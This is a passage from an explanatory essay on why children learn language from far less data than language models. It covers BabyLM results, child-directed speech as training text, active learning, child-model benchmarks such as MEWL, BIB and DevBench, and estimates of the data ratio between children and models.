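The winner averaged 54.4 on the language tasks and the organisers' system 54.1. GPT-2 trained on plain text scored 55.4, and the best text-only design reached 63.0. The organisers' system also used the GPT-2 design, so the correction didn't improve results on these tasks, though it raised the score for resemblance to human language users from 17.1 to 20.4. Charpentier concludes that interaction is not yet as effective as training on ordinary text. But the tasks don't measure conversation, where Frank expects feedback to help. A separate workshop project found that practice with a teacher model made small models' replies more grammatical and cohesive.

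Lisa Pearl, a linguist at the University of California, Irvine, has questioned whether models need what social interaction gives children. Researchers usually say it helps because children absorb more of what they hear when someone is engaging with them, but models don't seem to have trouble absorbing their training text. She therefore thinks we need to know why social input helps children before we can say whether it would help a model. She is also unsure what sensory input would do for current AI systems, except perhaps help them develop other abilities that flexible reasoning depends on.

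Pearl's point weakens the case for adding conversation to a model's training, but not Frank's explanation of how children learn from so few words. Conversation could still be part of that explanation if attention determines how much children take in.

Another difficulty, raised by Dupoux, is that young children learn to talk even in cultures where adults seldom speak directly to them. The Mayan children in his table heard only a fifth as much child-directed speech as the American city children in the same study. If simplified conversation were essential, the Mayan children should struggle to learn to talk. They may learn from overheard speech instead, or a small amount of conversation may be enough.

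### Child-directed speech as training text

Conversation with children also has short sentences and a lot of repetition, and researchers can test whether a model learns more per word from it than from other text. Frank worried in 2023 that even the best design might fail without "coherent, interactive dialogue about the here-and-now". He was encouraged by TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by a language model, because small models trained on it were surprisingly competent.

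Steven Feng, Noah Goodman and Frank tested the idea in *Is Child-Directed Speech Effective Training Data for Language Models?* (2024). They trained GPT-2 and RoBERTa models on 29 million words of child-directed speech and compared them with models trained on other text, including film subtitles, Wikipedia and the BabyLM mixture. Child-directed speech had no special value as training data. Ordering it by the children's ages made no difference, but keeping the turns of each conversation in order did. Feng, Goodman and Frank took the results as support for the view that children's advantage comes from how they learn rather than from better data.

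Their tests, like most BabyLM tests, measured comprehension. In *Child-directed speech facilitates production, not comprehension, in BabyLMs*, Bunzeck and Zarrieß (2026) tested how well models produce sentences. They trained models of the same design on several kinds of text, using 10 million words of each, then had the models complete sentence openings such as "I like to play with my". Half of the openings came from children's speech and half from educational web pages. Another language model judged whether each completed sentence was acceptable.

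| Training text | BLiMP | Acceptable endings, children's openings | Acceptable endings, web openings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child-directed speech | 63.7% | 92.8% | 44.1% |
| Artificial child-directed speech | 61.3% | 91.4% | 61.8% |
| BabyLM mixture | 67.4% | 80.9% | 37.5% |
| Educational web pages | 68.0% | 44.1% | 21.1% |
| Web pages, sentences of up to six words | 61.9% | 59.9% | 38.2% |

The model trained on child-directed speech did worse on grammar tests but was far better at finishing sentences, even ones from the web. Early in training it completed the example with "toys", while the web-trained model wrote "be a few of the world". Part of the advantage probably comes from shorter sentences, which offer fewer chances for a mistake. But the model trained only on short web sentences still did much worse than the one trained on child-directed speech.

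These results qualify Frank's remark that models trained on human-like amounts of data produce incoherent autocomplete. Ten million words of the right kind are enough for a model to produce acceptable short sentences, though not for the flexible reasoning that interested him. The results also suggest that the benefit doesn't depend on real conversation between an adult and a child, since artificial dialogue worked about as well. Bunzeck and Zarrieß cite an earlier finding by Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick that small models learned to write coherently sooner when the training text repeated more of its word sequences, and that making the text easy to read didn't help in itself.

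Text that no child would hear may be even better for benchmark scores. In *Qwenfant*, Edman and Fraser (2026) used a language model to condense BabyLM's English text and translate it into Dutch and Chinese. Together with changes to the model they trained, this raised their score by 11 points and put them first in the multilingual track when they submitted.

### Children who choose their own input

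Frank says little about active learning beyond remarking that models cannot "interact or intervene". Rowland, Westermann and colleagues (2026) develop the idea much further in *Constructing language*, proposing a constructivist framework in which children build their knowledge of language from what they hear. According to the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics' *Brains over Bots* (2025), children keep creating new opportunities to learn as they develop. A baby who can crawl can reach a new toy, and one who can point at something may prompt a parent to name it while the baby is paying attention to it. A language model normally receives the same text whatever it has already learned.

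Active learning, in which learners choose what to learn next, can let them learn from far less data. Suppose someone has to find a number between 1 and 1,000 by asking whether it is above some other number. If they start at 500 and halve the range each time, they need ten questions. If someone else picks the questions at random, they will typically need hundreds. The advantage grows with the number of possibilities, so active learning could in principle explain a very large data gap. But children can't halve the possible meanings of a word with every question, and nobody knows how much choosing their input reduces the data they need.

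Researchers have tested parts of this account. Campbell and colleagues cite work showing that 18-month-olds learn a name better when they hear it after pointing at the object. They also cite studies suggesting that parents name objects more often when the child is handling them. Both findings fit the framework. A child who gets better at directing attention might also learn faster with age, as in Frank's 2026 results. But the findings don't show how many more words a child would have to hear without that control. A researcher could measure this by letting one learner choose its input and giving the same input to a second learner that had no choice.

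Blind children again offer a rough guide. They begin reaching for objects that make a noise at 8 to 12 months, whereas sighted babies, within weeks of birth, reach for things they see. Blind children also seem to point less, and they take longer to establish shared attention with an adult. Having less control over what people talk to them about may therefore explain part of their vocabulary delay. If so, the factor of 1.4 includes the effects of both the reduced control and the lack of sight. It doesn't include the effect of the control they still have through touching things, making sounds and, later, asking questions.

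Some BabyLM entrants have given models a very limited kind of choice in their training. In the 2025 competition, Edman and Fraser's entry, which won the 10-million-word track for language tasks, trained a model to fill in hidden words, as many models do, but concentrated on the words it was worst at predicting. It scored one point higher than the organisers' best model. The method changes which parts of a fixed text the training focuses on, but the model still can't request sentences from outside that text.

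## Whether children and models are compared fairly

Frank's explanations all assume that children really learn more from less data, but he warns that much of the apparent difference may come from the tests. Researchers often give language models complex reasoning problems, while a child in a laboratory typically gets a simple task and plenty of help with it. A toddler who looks at the right picture gets credit for knowing a word, but a model that gets a logic puzzle wrong gets no credit for the parts it got right.

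Pearl gives an earlier example from research on speech segmentation, which is finding where words begin and end in continuous speech. Researchers used to score their segmentation models against perfect adult performance, and few of the psychologically plausible models did well. When researchers tested the same models on the tasks used to show that infants can segment speech, most did fine. Pearl adds that whether the models segment speech the way infants do is a separate question.

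Frank wants tests that suit both kinds of learner, and evidence that a model isn't just repeating answers from its training text. His companion comment, *Baby steps in evaluating the capacities of large language models* (2023), recommends the methods of developmental psychology for this. But most experiments with young children use more than language, so they are hard to give to a model that takes only text.

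### Tests for both children and models

Frank names two attempts at a fair comparison, MEWL for word learning and the Baby Intuitions Benchmark for social reasoning.

*MEWL* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) uses made-up words, so a model can't have memorized their meanings. In one kind of item, six pictures each show a single object with a new word. The objects vary in color, size and material, but each word always goes with the same shape. The test-taker then sees an object in a seventh picture and picks the word for it from five options. Other items teach words for numbers or spatial relations. In the pointing items, a hand points to one of three objects, and the new word names the feature that sets it apart. Guessing would score 20%.

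| Test-taker | Shape | Spatial relation | Number | Pointing | Average of nine tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 92% | 49% | 94% | 55% | 74% |
| Flamingo-1.1B, given pictures | 49% | 19% | 84% | 18% | 41% |
| GPT-3.5, given written descriptions | 97% | 20% | 23% | 27% | 63% |

GPT-3.5 did better than people on shapes, but Jiang and colleagues gave it descriptions written to suit each task instead of pictures. The model therefore only had to match a new word with a familiar English one, which is much easier than working out what a word refers to. Flamingo was given the pictures, but it also got 27,000 practice problems, while people got a short tutorial.

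MEWL borrows its tasks from research on children, but the people tested were adults, with an average age of 43. Some of the tasks were hard even for them, so children might do badly. The results can't show whether a model learns words as well as a child.

Researchers have since collected results from infants on the Baby Intuitions Benchmark. *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues, 2021) describes an item that tests whether the viewer expects others to have preferences. In eight short videos, a simple shape moves around a grid and always goes to the same one of two objects, which stays in roughly the same place. The objects then swap places. In one ending, the shape goes to its usual object in the new place. In the second, it goes to the usual place and reaches the other object. Infants tend to look longer at events that surprise them. Gandhi and colleagues measured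 a model's surprise by its largest prediction error during the video.

The three models scored the right ending as less surprising in 26%, 48% and 48% of cases, where guessing would give 50%. Two of them mostly predicted that the shape would go to whichever object was closer. The models had trained on more than 20,000 episodes, some of which showed shapes with consistent preferences.

In *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines*, Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues (2023) showed the videos to 11-month-olds over Zoom. The infants looked longer when the shape went to the wrong object, both in the first experiment and in a larger repeat. They also looked longer when a shape that had been taking efficient routes took a needless detour. But their looking times did not differ reliably on two harder items, which tested whether they linked a preference to one particular shape and whether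 they accepted that a shape might go to another object when its favorite was out of reach.

The infants' advantage is narrower than the list of tasks suggests. The 2021 models also did very well at predicting efficient routes, so they clearly lacked only one of the two abilities the infants showed. The evidence for that ability is fairly weak, since the infants' result only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.040 and 0.049). Hein and Diepold later reported in *Comparing Intuitions about Agents' Goals, Preferences and Actions* that a video transformer matched infants more closely than the earlier models had, though their analysis of its errors qualified that result.

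*DevBench* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2024), a project that includes Frank, compared models' answers with children's, including the children's mistakes. In a grammar item, the child hears "The brown horse chases the white dog" and chooses among four pictures, one of which might show a brown dog chasing a white horse. For each item, the researchers measured how much the spread of the model's choices over the pictures differed from that of people's choices, using Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the two match exactly. They also compared random halves of the human group with each other to see how low a score could realistically go. Scores can be compared only within a row of the results table.

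| Task and age group | People with people | Closest model | Untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking at the named picture, 18 to 30 months | 0.010 | 0.008 | 0.087 |
| Choosing a picture for a word, age 3 to adult | 0.091 | 0.179 | 0.740 |
| Choosing a picture for a sentence, age 11 to 12 | 0.028 | 0.576 | 0.908 |

On the toddlers' task, the best model matched people as closely as people matched one another. On the sentence test, the best model was closer to an untrained one than to the children. Tan and colleagues caution that this test may understate what the models can do, because it uses cartoons and models such as CLIP learned mostly from photographs. On the word task, weaker models answered more like younger children, and stronger ones more like older children and adults.

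These results support Frank's caveat, because a researcher who used only the toddlers' task would find no difference in performance. But models don't always do well on simple tests. *BabyVision* (2026) has 388 questions on visual skills that people develop early, before much language. In January 2026 it reported a gap of 44.4% between people and models, even though Gemini 3 Pro Preview was about 15 points ahead of the next model. Other recent projects also adapt children's tests. *BabyVLM-V2* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) turned the vision measures of the NIH Baby Toolbox, an American set of tests for young children, into ten tasks for models.

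### The data needed for the same skill

Frank doubts that fairer tests would close the gap. He points out that adults pass most of the evaluations that developers give to language models, despite having heard and read far less language than the models were trained on. Because the adults take the same tests as the models, this argument doesn't depend on easy tests for children.

The comparison depends on adults and models reaching about the same level, but a 2026 model knows far more than any one adult. It can answer questions about tax law, organic chemistry and Roman history in dozens of languages. Some of its training text went toward this breadth.

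Suppose that 1,000 specialists together know as much as Llama 3.1. If each has heard and read 400 million words, their total is 400 billion. Llama's training text, at 1.4 tokens a word, was about 11 trillion words, which is 28,000 times one specialist's total but only 28 times the group's. The real ratio would be higher than 28 because the specialists have heard and read many of the same things. The figure of 1,000 is invented, but the example shows that breadth of knowledge could account for a large part of the gap in total training data.

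Breadth can't explain why a model needs more text for something every child can do. Researchers can study that by choosing one skill and increasing the amount of text until a model learns it. In an early experiment of this kind, Zhang and colleagues tested RoBERTa models in 2021 on BLiMP's 12 categories of grammar. Warstadt and Bowman, who summarise the results, call a score near-human if it is no more than two percentage points below people's. A model trained on 10 million words reached that level in one category, one trained on 100 million in at most two, and one trained on 30 billion in six. One of those six was the rule that makes "Brett knew what many waiters find" acceptable and "Brett knew that many waiters find" unacceptable.

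A single ratio for "grammar" would hide large differences between categories. Assuming a person has heard 100 million words by puberty, the model needed at most a tenth of that for one category. For some of the others it needed up to 300 times as much as a person, and for half of them even that wasn't enough.

By 2023, however, BootBERT, the runner-up in BabyLM, had come within a point of RoBERTa's average after training on 100 million words. The average doesn't show how many categories BootBERT would pass, but most of the 300-fold difference on this test had disappeared in two years. The next table lists the examples together and adds GPT-3 for in-context learning.

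| Target | Person's words | Model's words | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First BLiMP category to reach near-human level | 100 million | 10 million | 0.1 |
| RoBERTa's BLiMP average | 100 million | 30 billion | 300 |
| Nearly the same average, BootBERT | 100 million | 100 million | 1 |
| In-context learning, GPT-3 and a five-year-old who hears much speech | 60 million | 212 billion | 3,500 |
| Knowledge of 1,000 specialists, Llama 3.1 | 400 billion | 11 trillion | 28 |

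All these ratios are upper limits, since a better-designed model might need less text, as BootBERT did. In-context learning supports Frank's argument better than grammar does, but its ratio could still fall considerably.

*Baby Scale* looks more closely at the low end of the data range. Feng and colleagues used transcripts of head-camera recordings from 20 English-speaking families with children aged 6 to 36 months. They trained a separate model on each family's speech, which averaged 142,000 tokens, and another on all of it, about 2.8 million tokens. They tested the models on Zorro, a test like BLiMP with a small vocabulary, on which guessing would score 50%. Models of the GPT-2 design averaged 55% when trained on single families, and the one trained on all the families scored 67%.

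World knowledge did not improve. On EWoK, which tests whether a model can tell plausible situations from implausible ones, models trained on single families' transcripts scored 50.2% and those trained on all the families' transcripts together scored 50.1%, where guessing would score 50%. Unfamiliar words can't be the reason, because the researchers kept only test items whose tokens all appeared in the transcripts. Feng and colleagues suggest that conversations at home may contain too little information about the wider world. When they trained models on up to 200 million words of artificial conversations between children and caregivers, scores on both tests rose steadily with the amount of text.

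This is weak evidence about a whole childhood, since 2.8 million tokens is less than half of what Frank estimates for even a five-year-old who has heard little speech. It does show that the amount of text needed to learn grammar is a poor guide to the amount needed for world knowledge. A count of the words children have heard also leaves out what they learn about the world by watching and handling things.

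### Rereading and self-talk

BootBERT's ratio of 1 depends on counting each word of the training text once. Cuskley, Woods and Flaherty (2024), in *The Limitations of Large Language Models for Understanding Human Language and Cognition*, object to this way of counting because BabyLM entrants often trained on the text hundreds of times. A child hears about 10 million words by age two, but a model that trains on 10 million words 100 times has processed a billion.

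Counting every pass through the training data would make models look less efficient. Compared with a person who has encountered 100 million words, ELC-BERT would go from the same number of words to over 450 times as many, or 20 times as many if it had made only 20 passes. GPT-3's count would hardly change, because its 300 billion training tokens already include the repeats.

Whether to make this correction depends on the question. Someone asking whether the speech children hear contains enough evidence to learn grammar should count the text once, because repetition adds no new information. Counting every pass makes sense for measuring how much work the learner has to do, but then the child's repetitions should be counted too. The First 1,000 Days model was based on the assumption that infants go over each day's speech many times.

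Zhao, Duan and Cai (2025) argue in *The Missing Half of Language Learning in Current Developmental Language Models* that children produce much of their language input themselves. A child who sees a toy train may silently activate the word "train", or say "The train goes choo-choo!" while playing. The brain then replays some of the day's language during sleep. Zhao and colleagues write that self-talk "effectively doubles" a child's exposure, and that replay might make 100 million words equivalent to 300 million.

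Neither number was measured. Preschoolers who talk to themselves more tend to have faster vocabulary growth, but Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has established which causes which. They have better evidence for sleep, citing a study in which children who napped after learning new words remembered them better in the long run than children who didn't.

Even taken at face value, these effects would reduce the ratio only modestly. Doubling and then tripling a child's input would multiply it by six and reduce GPT-3's ratio from 3,500 to about 590. To reduce the ratio by three orders of magnitude, the brain would have to supply about a thousand words for every word the child hears. At Frank's upper bound of a million words heard a month, that is 33 million words a day. Continuous speech at Dupoux's rate of 400 milliseconds a word would produce only 216,000 words a day. The brain would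 have to replay speech around the clock at about 150 times normal speed, or 15 times for a child at Frank's lower bound.

Cuskley and colleagues suggest that children's total input, including everything they see and hear, may be closer in scale to a model's, but they add that nobody can yet measure it. Self-talk and replay can't give a child a word that nobody has said to or near them, so any help they give comes from getting more out of language the child has already heard.
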